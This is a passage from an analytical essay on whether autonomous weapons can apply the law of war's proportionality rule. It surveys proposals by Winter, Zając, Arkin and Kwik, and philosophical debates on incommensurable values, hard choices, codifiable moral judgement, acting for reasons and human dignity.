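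Lawyers, ethicists, officers and policymakers would set the weights before anyone deployed the weapon. Winter thinks they would judge more calmly than a soldier in danger. He points out that governments already put a monetary value on lives. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation valued a "statistical life" at $9.6 million. States could agree on weights by treaty, and could give civilian harm more weight than the law now requires.

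Winter also wants the calculation to include all the relevant harms. Many states measure the advantage of an attack as part of a whole operation, which makes the advantage look larger. He accepts this if they also count the overall harm, including lasting damage to civilians' physical and mental health.

He contrasts his proposal with German guidelines for self-driving cars, which allow software to reduce the number of injuries in a crash but return control to the driver when the choice is between one life and another. A weapon may have no time to return control to a human operator, or the enemy may be jamming its radio.

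Converting military gains into lives is the weakest part of the proposal. Zając observes that commanders can usually estimate roughly how many people an attack will kill, but can much less often estimate how many it will save. Destroying a bridge, for example, might shorten a campaign or make no difference.

Winter also departs from the law by calling an attack disproportionate whenever the harm outweighs the gain, whereas the law forbids only excessive harm. A consistent utilitarian would also count enemy soldiers' deaths as harm, which the proportionality rule does not. Winter does not specify an algorithm, and whoever wrote one would have to settle these differences first.

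### Zając's three ways to comply

Zając's simplest method is to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, so that the question of excessive harm never arises. They could then fight at sea, in the air, and in deserts, polar regions and fortified zones. A fighter jet could fly itself in empty airspace and hand control to a human for ground attacks. Near civilians, a robot could take precautions that would be too dangerous for a soldier, such as waiting for the enemy to shoot first.

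Where civilians are present, a commander could judge a strike beforehand and set the limit on civilian harm. According to Zając, pilots already fly missions with such limits. He suspects that a pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may lower the estimate of civilian harm, consciously or not, and software would not have that motive. But the commander's judgement can go out of date, depending on the target. A railway line that supplies the enemy will probably matter just as much the next day, while a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may become unimportant within an hour.

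This doesn't help with a tank that nobody knew about until the weapon found it. For such targets, Zając proposes a "price tag" on each class of equipment. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian lives it was worth losing to destroy a tank in a given sector. The tag would reflect only the general advantage of wearing down the enemy's forces and would ignore any advantage specific to a particular tank's position.

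Suppose the staff set a limit of two expected civilian deaths per tank for the next three days. A weapon finds a tank beside a row of houses. It estimates that a missile fired from the north would kill three civilians on average, and one fired from the east would kill 1.2. It rejects the northern approach and attacks from the east.

Suppose the crew had abandoned the tank that morning because of a broken track. The estimate is still 1.2 and the tag is still two, so the weapon attacks. But destroying the tank brings almost no advantage, so the harm is excessive. The weapon's arithmetic is correct, but the staff had set the tag for a working tank.

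Zając accepts that weapons will probably fail to recognise abandoned equipment and wants commanders to allow for this. If three in ten tanks in the sector are wrecks, and destroying a wreck is worth nothing, the average tank is worth 30 percent less and the tag should fall from 2 to 1.4. The attack from the east would still pass the proportionality test. If half the tanks were wrecks, the tag would fall to 1 and the attack would not pass. A lower tag means fewer pointless deaths, but the weapon still can't identify the wrecks.

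A tag can also be too low. If the tank were about to fire on a trapped platoon, a commander might accept three civilian deaths to stop it, but the weapon would still reject the northern approach. Zając welcomes this kind of error because it makes the weapon more cautious than a human.

He makes another exception for an enemy that is about to surrender. He argues that if the news does not reach the weapon in time, the weapon is in the same position as a soldier who never received the message. This comparison works for a lost message but less well for a visible surrender, because a soldier who saw the crew climbing out with their hands up could stop without a new order.

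Other scholars reject any attempt to assign values to targets in advance. Marcus Wagner, whom Zając quotes, thinks nobody can determine beforehand the value of destroying a radar installation at a particular moment. Zając replies that commanders need to know it only a few hours ahead. He adds that if even that were impossible, nobody could use artillery or torpedoes, which take time to reach their targets.

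Louise Doswald-Beck objects that nobody can say how many civilians a factory is worth. Zając agrees that exact figures are impossible, but he believes reasonable people would accept that killing one civilian to destroy a tank is usually not excessive and that killing a hundred almost always is. The staff would still have to choose a number between one and a hundred. Haque's rule against attacks that are not clearly proportionate would push them towards the low end.

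### Working software and paper designs

The governor ran as software, but only in a simulation with invented weapons data. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion prototype that advises on responsibility before a mission. In an interview with Weng on the website Robohub, Arkin said that his group had also developed a version of the governor for health care.

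The COINE framework is a design on paper, and Kwik and colleagues make no claim about how feasible each module would be. However, Zurek and colleagues cite a 2022 study as experimental verification of some of its formulas for legal tests. The same Amsterdam institutes also published a six-page conference paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022). A later position paper, *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), discusses how to combine the scores with uncertainty about an attack's effects. Winter and Zając present arguments but do not provide code.

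The published designs may be a poor guide to what armed forces have. Kwik and colleagues think militaries may be developing comparable systems and would probably keep them secret.

Legal scholars still debate the rules such systems would apply. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following laws demands far more of a machine than people realise, partly because the meanings of words vary. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, asks whether the law has to change to govern autonomous weapons effectively.

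The governor's simulated missions are good evidence that a computer can apply a version of the proportionality rule once people have supplied the values, but not that the values are right. If the designers had written "none" instead of "low" in the second row of their table, the program would have run just as well but would not have dropped the bomb near the taxi.

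## Whether moral judgement can be reduced to numbers or rules

Arkin, Winter and Zając all rely on people to supply the values, which assumes that people can state them. There are two philosophical arguments against that assumption. The first is that civilian lives and military advantage can't be measured on a common scale, so no number can express how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The second is that nobody can write out moral judgement in full as a set of rules. Philosophers have used both arguments against machines, but the arguments might apply equally to human commanders.

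### Lawyers without a scale

Noll (2013), a professor of international law, asks in *Analogy at War* what scale a commander could use to compare civilian deaths with a military gain. Noll finds that other lawyers have no answer and proceed without one. Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College writes that the proportionality rule relates "dissimilar values" to each other, then discusses which harms and gains to count. Ian Henderson, a legal officer in the Australian air force, asks how many deaths would be excessive in an attack on a munitions factory, and offers advice but no number. Poland and Syria had already raised the problem when states were negotiating Additional Protocol I.

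Noll suspects that the lawyers are wrong to compare civilian loss and military advantage directly. Nobody could measure a point against a spring, but a point is to a line as a spring is to a river. Civilian loss and military advantage might likewise each be related to some third thing. Noll proposes that commanders think of the endangered civilians as a political community whose future they must preserve. This might change a commander's attitude, but it gives no way to tell whether four deaths are too many.

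Having a common unit would not necessarily help either. Noll retells a story from the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* about a 2002 meeting where Israeli military lawyers had to write down how many unmarried Palestinian men aged 18 to 45 could die to prevent an attack that was certain to kill one Israeli man of the same age. Both sides of the trade-off were measured in lives, as in Winter's proposal, but the answers ranged from zero to "as many as needed". Daniel Reisner, who headed the department, answered two. He thought a different wording might change his answer, but eight did not seem right to him.

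This range of answers shows that the lawyers disagreed, but it doesn't prove that there is no correct way to weight the values, because some of the lawyers may have been wrong. The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that experts could also agree about every value at stake and agree that no single way of weighting those values is correct.

### Incommensurable, incomparable or on a par

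Two values are incommensurable if they cannot be measured on a common scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that this alone does not make a choice difficult. Her *Hard Choices* (2017) compares a slice of apple pie with a lifetime achievement. No common unit measures what they contribute to a person's life, but anyone can tell which contributes more. An officer can likewise see without such a unit that one sniper does not justify bombarding a village.

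Incomparability is a stronger claim. Two options are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparative relation holds between them. Chang thinks this is rarer than it seems. She proposes that many difficult options are on a par, meaning they can still be compared even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls a choice between such options a hard choice.

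Parity sounds odd because two weights or lengths are never on a par. Chang explains it by asking how much two options differ in value and whether the difference favours either of them. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If one is better, the difference favours it. If they are on a par, the difference is real but favours neither. An attack and a decision to hold fire, for example, differ greatly even if neither is the better choice.

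Philosophers use these words inconsistently. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz and Wang both call two options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equally good. Wang also calls every choice between such options hard, whether or not they are on a par, and this wider sense of "hard choice" is convenient.

### The small-improvement argument

Raz imagined somebody choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. The same argument works for a strike. Suppose a commander can destroy a rocket launcher in a town, and expects the strike to kill four civilians. The commander might reason as follows:

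1. The strike is neither better nor worse than holding back.
2. A strike that kills three civilians is better than one that kills four, if nothing else changes.
3. The strike that kills three is still not better than holding back.
4. If the strike that kills four and holding back were equally good, anything better than that strike would also be better than holding back.

If the original strike and holding back were equally good, premises 2 and 4 would imply that the improved strike is better than holding back. This contradicts premise 3, so the original strike and holding back are not equally good. Since neither is better than the other, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

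This breaks completeness, the condition that one of those relations must always hold. It also means no single set of scores can reproduce the commander's judgements. If holding back scores zero and the original strike is neither better nor worse, that strike must score zero too. The improved strike must then score more than zero, so the software would recommend it even though the commander would not.

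Developers train a machine-learning model with an objective function, which turns every result into a single number for the model to raise or lower. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if some human values cannot be put into a single number, there are choices that AI cannot and should not resolve.

He also doubts that a machine could learn people's values by watching what they choose. The same doubt applies to the hypothetical choices that DeWees and colleagues would put to commanders. An officer who has to choose between the two options might pick the strike despite having no preference, and the software would still record that the launcher was worth at least four lives. As Wang observes, a choice looks the same from outside whether somebody preferred the option all along, picked it arbitrarily or came to prefer it after long thought.

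### Doubts about the premises

A commander facing a hard choice may not know which option is better. Some philosophers explain all hard choices this way, and there is much that commanders don't know. Noll cites two 2011 articles, by Jonathan Schroden and Stephen Downes-Martin, about how American forces in Afghanistan assessed their operations. He reads them as showing that one of the world's most advanced militaries could not tell what it was achieving there. A commander who does not know what a strike will gain can hardly compare that gain with anything else.

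Chang replies with cases that leave little room for ignorance. You might taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and find that neither tastes better. Whipped cream might improve the pie without making it taste better than the sorbet. You are the authority on what tastes good to you, so you are not missing any information. She says the same about choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. If these choices are hard because of how the options compare, she argues, choices that also involve ignorance may be hard for the same reason.

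The argument is more secure for desserts than for air strikes, partly because no commander is the authority on what a stranger's life is worth. Chang adds that people do not need to know that neither option is better. They need only practical certainty, which is as much confidence as the stakes demand. But she accepts that practical certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are higher, and they are seldom higher than in a decision to kill. Still, it would be strange if values were easier to measure when lives were involved.

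Other philosophers, including John Broome, think the problem is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not help. "Better" may also have borderline cases, where one option is neither clearly better than another nor clearly not better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Broome's argument depends on a controversial principle that has drawn many counterexamples. A simpler argument for vagueness is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so there is no need to add a mysterious new relation such as parity.

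If these philosophers are right, programmers have less to worry about. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, accepts that people may settle borderline cases of a vague word by arbitrarily making the word more precise. A programmer who sets a casualty threshold makes "excessive" more precise in this way. Any threshold within the borderline range would then be permissible, but one outside it would still be a mistake.

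The encyclopedia also describes a more radical reply from Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl. They argue that the way comparative words work rules out hard choices, because one of any two things must be at least as good as the other. If they are right, at least one of the commander's first three judgements is false, however natural they all seem.

### Comparable after all?

Even if the small-improvement argument succeeds, it doesn't show whether striking and holding back are incomparable or on a par. Chang argues that such options are comparable. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, so we can compare composers with sculptors. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. She thinks that no small step in the series could suddenly make the comparison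 with Mozart impossible.

The commander could reason in the same way from a strike that would kill 400 civilians to destroy one rocket launcher, which is plainly worse than holding back. If we reduce the number of deaths one at a time from 400 to four, no single step seems large enough to make the options incomparable. However, this kind of reasoning is risky because it would also prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains you remove, one at a time.

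The answer matters because Chang thinks the rational response depends on how the options relate. In her view, a rational person may pick either of two equally good options, but reason cannot guide a choice between incomparable ones. Raz disagrees. He thinks that even if a pear and a banana are incomparable, someone can rationally choose the pear because they want it. Chang replies that if the desire is relevant, it should have been part of the comparison from the start. In a decision about a strike, a commander's desire to attack should not be part of the comparison.

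Chang thinks that if the options are on a par, nothing about how they compare would justify flipping a coin. It seems wrong to flip a coin over whether to kill four people, but this is weak evidence for parity, because it might seem just as wrong if the options were exactly equal.

### Software that reports no winner

People compare a military gain with civilian deaths whenever they judge an attack excessive, and in easy cases they agree. A machine could do the same with a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unordered. Under the economist Amartya Sen's rule for such rankings, a person may choose any option that is not worse than another available option. The commander's software would reject the strike that kills four if the strike that kills three was available. It would then present two acceptable options, the strike that kills three and not striking.

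Engineers often build partial rankings with Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Wang objects that this method does not distinguish hard choices from easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both remain as options, because each achieves something the other does not. Bombarding a village to kill a sniper would also remain, because holding back leaves the sniper alive. Software using this method could reject attacks that cause needless harm, but it could never reject an attack as disproportionate.

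Wang suggests giving the software several value functions, each with slightly different weights, and having it recommend an option only if all of them agree. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Suppose that destroying the launcher is worth 100 points, holding back scores zero, and three functions subtract 20, 30 or 40 points for each civilian death:

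| Expected civilian deaths | Score at 20 per death | Score at 30 per death | Score at 40 per death | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 20 | Strike |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | −20 | No winner |
| 4 | 20 | −20 | −60 | No winner |
| 6 | −20 | −80 | −140 | Hold back |

All three functions rank a strike that causes three deaths above one that causes four, but they differ on whether either strike is better than holding back. With a larger change, all three give the same answer. Using all three therefore lets the software reproduce the commander's judgements, which no single function could do. Goodman's argument works against software that relies on one objective function, but it does not rule out a machine that can recognise a hard choice.

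*Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2023) notes that parity is not transitive. The strike that kills three may be on a par with holding back, and holding back may be on a par with the strike that kills four, yet the first strike is better than the second. Laitinen and Sahlgren fear that a machine would need a hugely complex set of data about pairs of options to learn such relations. The example eases this worry, because its three simple functions produce the same pattern without any data about pairs. But the functions cannot show whether "no winner" means parity, incomparability or vagueness.

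Somebody still has to choose the functions. If the strictest one subtracted 33 points per death instead of 40, the strike that kills three would be acceptable under every function, and the commander would not learn that the decision was close. Designers could base the functions on officers' answers, but the result would then depend on which officers they asked. If they used the Israeli lawyers' answers, a function based on the answer of zero and one based on "as many as needed" would give opposite results for almost every strike. Wang explores the method only as a concept and does not test it in practice.

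Partial rankings can also lead to bad results over a series of decisions. Suppose the commander approves the strike that kills three and then cancels it, which is permissible because holding back is not worse. The next day, only the strike that kills four is possible. This is not worse than holding back either, so the commander approves it. Each decision was permissible, but the commander has ended up with a worse strike than the one cancelled the day before. To prevent this, the software could record rejected options and warn the commander before he or she accepts a worse one. Broome similarly suggests that people should stick to an earlier choice unless they are ready to disown it.

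A more practical problem is that referring hard choices to a human takes time. Wang points out that a self-driving car would become dangerous if it handed every hard choice to its driver, and thinks the same is probably true of military uses. A weapon that finds no best option and cannot reach a commander needs a default it can follow without deciding which option is better, such as Haque's rule of holding fire when in doubt.

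### Can only people settle a hard choice?

Chang thinks machines will inevitably make decisions for us, and that designers should make them recognise hard choices. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview for the Oxford student newspaper, she argues that current systems force a ranking where none exists. She thinks they should instead present hard choices to people, who can settle them by committing to an option. Somebody who commits to being a philosopher rather than a lawyer gains a new reason to be a philosopher by doing so. Chang thinks that machines, however sophisticated, cannot create reasons in this way, and Laitinen and Sahlgren agree.

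Wang reaches a similar view for a different reason. To settle a hard choice properly, a person has to form a preference where they had none, often by reconsidering what matters most to them. No known technology lets a machine revise its own goals as freely as people do. It might also be dangerous to try, because such a machine might adopt goals that its designers never intended. A weapon, for example, might come to place less value on civilian lives.

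Commitment seems better suited to choosing a career than to deciding on a strike. Someone who commits to a career in philosophy mostly shapes their own life, but when a commander commits to a strike, the people who die are strangers. It is hard to see why a reason the commander created by an act of will should matter to them.

Commanders can also commit to a standard in advance. Goodman discusses software that recommends job candidates, for which researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness. He thinks only people can commit to one of them, but accepts that a program may then apply it. By the same reasoning, officers could commit to Zając's limit of two expected deaths per tank and let a weapon apply it.

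Apart from the point about commitment, the argument applies equally to people and machines. If civilian lives and military advantage have no common scale, officers don't have one either. The law seems to allow for this, since two reasonable commanders may make opposite decisions about the same target. Software that used any of the permissible weightings would therefore decide as a reasonable commander could.

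However, using the same software everywhere would remove the variation between officers' judgements. If every weapon subtracted 20 points per death, every strike like the one on the launcher would go ahead with four expected deaths, whereas officers with a range of permissible weightings would have called some of them off. Chang has a related worry that machines that force a ranking on a large scale would distort a great many choices in the same way.

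### Judgement that no rulebook contains

Even if officers agreed on every number, software would still need a way to determine when the numbers apply. In 1979 the philosopher John McDowell argued that no set of rules could capture what a virtuous person knows. He followed Aristotle, who thought that generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. McDowell wrote that, however thoughtful the author of the rules was, cases "would inevitably turn up" in which applying them mechanically would seem wrong.

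Jonathan Dancy went further and argued for particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all. A fact that counts against an act in one situation may count in favour of it in another. For example, the fact that a building is full of people normally counts against bombing it, but counts in favour if they are all enemy soldiers. A defender of rules would say that the rule should refer to civilians rather than people in general. A particularist would reply that the new rule will also have exceptions, such as civilians who have taken up arms, and that the exceptions to those exceptions never end.

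Many philosophers who believe in moral rules accept that rules cannot fully replace judgement. John Stuart Mill thought that nobody could frame rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. Brad Hooker, who judges acts by whether they follow the rules with the best consequences, accepts that seeing whether a rule applies can take imagination and sensitivity. For example, a ban on attacking cultural property is of little use to somebody who cannot recognise a shrine. If so, even a complete list of rules would not be enough for a machine without judgement.

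The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned these ideas into an objection to autonomous weapons in 2015:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could write it out in full as rules.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

They add that the people who fight wars must be able to exercise moral judgement, which makes the conclusion a reason against using such weapons. They suggest that moral judgement might depend on consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, rather than on rules. They do not choose between these, but they think a computer could have none of them. They rely partly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that formal rules could reproduce the skill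 and intuition behind human decisions.

Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that better technology could not overcome. Their premises, if true, apply to every future machine. But the objection therefore depends on very general claims about morality and computers, which are much harder to establish than a fault in a particular weapon.

### Learning without written rules

The first premise is doubtful because programmers no longer have to write down the rules that a system follows. In machine learning, they write a procedure for learning from examples, and the system finds patterns in them. Computers can recognise faces this way, even though nobody can write down how to recognise a friend's face. Kwik and colleagues would use this method to score attacks. Language models can also generate a discussion of a moral case without a programmer having written a rule for it.

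Purves and colleagues could answer that a trained model is still a long list of numbers and instructions, so it contains rules of a kind. That is true, but it makes "codifiable" ambiguous. It might mean that people can state moral judgement as principles they can understand and apply. McDowell gives reasons to doubt this, but a learned system does not need such principles, so the first premise would be false. It might instead mean that some computer program, however long and obscure, could reproduce moral judgement. The first premise is then plausible, but McDowell's argument gives little support to the second premise. The objection works only if both premises are true in the same sense of the word.

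McDowell's point about exceptions still matters for learned systems. A model trained on thousands of attacks may make serious errors in a situation unlike any of them, and its designers may be unable to find out why. Experiments are needed to establish how often this happens and whether it happens more often than with soldiers. Better training might reduce these errors, so the problem is not the permanent barrier that Purves and colleagues had in mind.

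### Patterns in human judgement

There is also a more general reason to think some program might be capable of moral judgement. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that two situations cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some descriptive fact. If two strikes were identical in every detail, including weapons, victims, intentions and the state of the war, one could not be disproportionate and the other acceptable. So in principle the facts determine the moral answer, even if the connection is too complicated for anyone to state.

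Moral judgement might also be too complicated for a machine to learn. Laitinen and Sahlgren stress that small factual differences can make large moral differences, and vice versa. For example, a part may be worth little by itself, but a machine may be useless without it. A system that judges attacks by how closely they resemble earlier ones could therefore be misled. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that machines need to be trained on people's evaluations as well as facts.

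People seem to face the same difficulty and to deal with it by recognising patterns. If officers can learn roughly the same limits from training scenarios, as some of the experts in Quebec said, it is not obvious why a machine never could. A person's judgements also come from a brain, a physical system. If a computer could simulate a brain in enough detail, it should produce the same judgements without anyone writing down a moral rule.

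Purves and colleagues think most philosophers of mind would doubt that such a simulation could have a mind. If it still gave the same answers as a person, the disagreement would be about whether those answers were moral judgements. Purves and colleagues separately object that the machine in this case would not act for the right reasons.

### Rules for a narrow task

Even if morality as a whole cannot be codified, the small part that applies to a weapon might be. Its rules do not have to cover how to be a good friend or when to break a promise. Zając's argument about autonomous weapons at sea and in empty airspace depends on this idea, because the rules can be short where there are no civilians.

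Exceptions arise even at sea. A crew may abandon ship and enter the water, where the law protects them, or a fishing boat may drift into the area. Designers can write rules for the exceptions they think of, and there are fewer at sea than in a town. Zając's example of the abandoned tank shows how easily exceptions arise on land. Somebody also has to judge whether a place is simple enough for the rules and notice when it no longer is. A limited task still requires judgement, but people can exercise more of it before they launch the weapon.

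Armies give people rules too. A pilot who must refuse any strike above a casualty threshold will sometimes refuse one that would have saved more people than it killed. The objection that rules have exceptions therefore applies to this pilot as much as to a machine. The usual reply is that the pilot can notice that something is wrong and call a superior. A machine could do this as well if it could recognise unfamiliar situations, although that is one of the harder things to teach it. The objection applies to machines alone only if they can never learn to see the exceptions that people see, and neither McDowell nor Dancy shows that they can't.

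People also miss exceptions and make other mistakes. Purves and colleagues distinguish moral mistakes from mistakes about the facts, such as taking a camera for a rifle, and from mistakes in carrying out a decision, such as firing too late. They accept that machines may make fewer mistakes of fact and execution than soldiers. A weapon without moral judgement could therefore kill fewer innocent people than a soldier who has it. They regard the lack of moral judgement as a strong reason not to use such a weapon, but think a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

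## Whether a machine can act for moral reasons

Suppose engineers built a weapon that never made a mistake and attacked only when a reasonable commander could have attacked. Its decisions would be right even though nobody could write moral judgement out as rules. Some philosophers and lawyers think it would still be wrong to let this weapon kill, either because it has no moral reasons for what it does or because it fails to respect the people it kills.

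### Calculating and judging

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, put forward a version of this view in 1976. The Social Science Research Council's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computation, so people can program a machine to do it. Choosing requires judgement, which also draws on emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Weizenbaum accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but he thought people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

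In *Double Elevation*, the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos (2020) draws on Weizenbaum to discuss the law of war. Kalpouzos recalls that John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked, "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum called even asking the question "a monstrous obscenity".

Kalpouzos thinks armies use technology to rise above their enemies, by killing from a distance, and above their own failings, by replacing unreliable human judgement. In his view, lawyers help them by asking only whether a machine could comply with the rules, because they are then treating the law as something an algorithm could contain. He wants a law of war that depends on the judgement of people in the situation, including their emotions and imagination.

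Kalpouzos relies partly on Dreyfus, who argued that things matter to people because of their bodies, needs, pains and upbringing. A computer would need a model of all this before the same things could matter to it. He also applies the argument to machine learning and writes that AI had so far failed at anything beyond mechanical tasks. That is no longer true, since language models can now analyse moral dilemmas in some detail.

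But Weizenbaum's objection would apply even to a computer judge whose verdicts were as good as a human's. It is less clear why compassion and wisdom would matter if the verdict would be the same without them.

### Two soldiers who break no rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer an answer in their 2015 article. Their second objection to autonomous weapons applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake:

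1. Someone who kills in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for reasons at all.
3. So there is something wrong with a killing by an autonomous weapon, even if a soldier could rightly have killed the same person.

The second premise depends on what it takes to act for a reason. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks a person needs something like a belief that a fact counts for or against an act. For Mark Schroeder, the fact has to strike the person as important, so that they find themselves thinking about it. The captain in Solis's case tried to drive the occupants out before he fired, which suggests that he saw the child's presence as a reason to hold back. Software could subtract points for the child without believing anything or being struck by the child's presence. Purves and colleagues think AI can have neither attitude.

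They defend the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war for the chance to kill people he hates. He attacks only enemy soldiers and never causes excessive civilian harm, so he breaks no rule. The other is a sociopath who also follows the rules. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he does not see their suffering as a reason to stop. If it seems wrong to send either man to war, then a soldier's reasons for killing matter as well as his choice of targets. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, since it follows the rules without caring about the people they protect.

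The racist soldier is weaker evidence than he seems, because he kills for a bad reason and a weapon has no reason at all. It is also hard not to suspect that he would shoot prisoners if nobody were watching, which a weapon that never makes mistakes would not do. The sociopath is a closer comparison, although he arouses some of the same suspicion. Purves and colleagues admit that armies cannot screen out every sociopath, but they think it would be much worse to send large numbers of them to war as a matter of policy, and they liken using autonomous weapons to such a policy.

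Philosophers have long disagreed about how much motives matter. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) describes one tradition that focuses on the killer's intentions and another that focuses on whether the target is liable to attack, for instance because he is responsible for an unjust threat. If only liability matters, the racist soldier is a bad man who kills permissibly, and a weapon without motives could also kill permissibly.

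However, liability cannot justify the deaths of bystanders such as the mother and child in the captain's case, who had done nothing to make themselves liable to attack. Their deaths differ from murder partly because the captain did not intend to kill them. If a weapon has no intentions, that distinction has to depend on the intentions of someone else.

### Can the commander supply the reasons?

The people who deploy a weapon usually have reasons for doing so. A commander may want to stop an invasion or protect wounded men. Nobody complains that an artillery shell has no reasons, because the gunner has them.

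The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that autonomous weapons carry out rules people have given them and do not decide anything themselves. On his view, whenever one of them kills, a person has decided to kill. That person may not know which target the weapon will hit, but Heller points out that this was already true of older weapons. Armed forces have used Mark 46 torpedoes, which seek out any submarine within range, since the 1960s. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine fired automatically at any submarine whose sound matched that of Soviet submarines.

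Purves and colleagues reply that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, can choose between targets and courses of action, as a soldier would. Armies want it for precisely this ability. The racist soldier's commander may have had excellent reasons for sending him, but those reasons did not make up for the soldier's own bad ones.

But a soldier's motives matter because he is an agent who acts on them. If the weapon is not an agent, it has no motives that could conflict with the commander's reasons, and it looks like a tool after all. If it is an agent, it presumably does act for reasons, and the second premise is false. Purves and Jenkins later came closer to the view that the weapon is a tool. In a 2020 article with Michael Skerker, which Heller quotes, they doubted that a weapon that was not a full moral agent could break the relationship between its target and the person who deploys it.

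How far a strike reflects the commander's reasons also depends on the system's design. When Zając's staff set a limit of two expected civilian deaths per tank, they accept every strike within that limit, although they have never seen the houses beside the tank. A system that learns to score attacks from examples, as Kwik and colleagues propose, might approve a strike unlike anything its designers or the commander had considered. In that case, nobody would have weighed that kind of harm against that kind of gain, even in general terms.

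Purves and colleagues accept that the right-reasons objection has an awkward consequence. It applies to a smarter landmine that spares civilians but not to an ordinary one that kills anyone who steps on it, because only the smarter one would choose whom to kill, and it would choose without the right reasons. They answer that saving enough lives could outweigh this objection too, and suggest that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well be enough.

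### Dignity and respect

Other critics object to how the machine treats the person it kills. In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that the rights to life and due process forbid delegating lethal force to a machine unless a human has judged each use legitimate. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, also wanted a human to make a fresh decision each time. He wrote that a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to such a decision. He thought that letting it decide may mean treating a human being as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting".

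Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, applies the idea more narrowly. He argues that handing important, value-based reasoning to machines damages human dignity, so humans should decide whenever humanity and military necessity conflict. That would cover most proportionality judgements. But he sees no need for human involvement in more automatic and instinctive behaviour, such as close-quarters combat. This is odd if dignity requires one person to recognise another, because soldiers in close combat can see the people they kill.

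Leveringhaus tests the dignity argument against ordinary warfare. An artillery operator fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions, killing one soldier while the men near him survive, and nobody may ever know why he was the one who died. Leveringhaus argues that an autonomous weapon that picks one enemy soldier out of three is no more arbitrary. A critic might answer that the artillery operator knows what it is to lose a life, but Leveringhaus doubts that this knowledge plays much part in modern war, citing the NATO pilots over Kosovo, who never saw the people they bombed. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten human dignity or none of them do.

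A defender of dignity could consistently accept that they all do, but as Leveringhaus notes, this would support pacifism rather than a ban on one type of weapon.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a different argument in 2016. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat other people as persons, and that whatever we do to someone should express an attitude towards that person. A soldier who checks whether somebody is a civilian acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be attacked. When a machine checks instead, this relationship between persons seems to be missing.

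Sparrow raises the objection that an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know whom it will kill either. If that officer can stand in a relationship of respect to the victims, so can one who launches an autonomous weapon. He therefore bases his case on what using such weapons expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for their humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared convention. Sparrow argues that because most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone is deeply disrespectful, it is disrespectful, and states should ban it.

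This argument depends on what people feel rather than what machines can do, so better AI would not answer it, but a change in people's feelings might. Most respondents in Arkin's survey rejected killing by autonomous robots. If only 10 percent did so a generation later, Sparrow's objection would lose most of its force, even if the weapons worked exactly as before. Sparrow accepts that conventions of respect can change and admits that the theoretical basis for a ban is weaker than some critics have claimed.

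Heller questions whether victims would share the feeling. Someone hit by a bomb cannot know whether a person or a machine released it. A victim face to face with the attacker might even prefer a machine, because it would not kill out of racial hatred and might shoot more accurately, causing less pain. Heller also cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who points out that someone killed by a human may also suffer the anguish of begging for mercy from a person who could show it but does not.

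### Real soldiers and imagined machines

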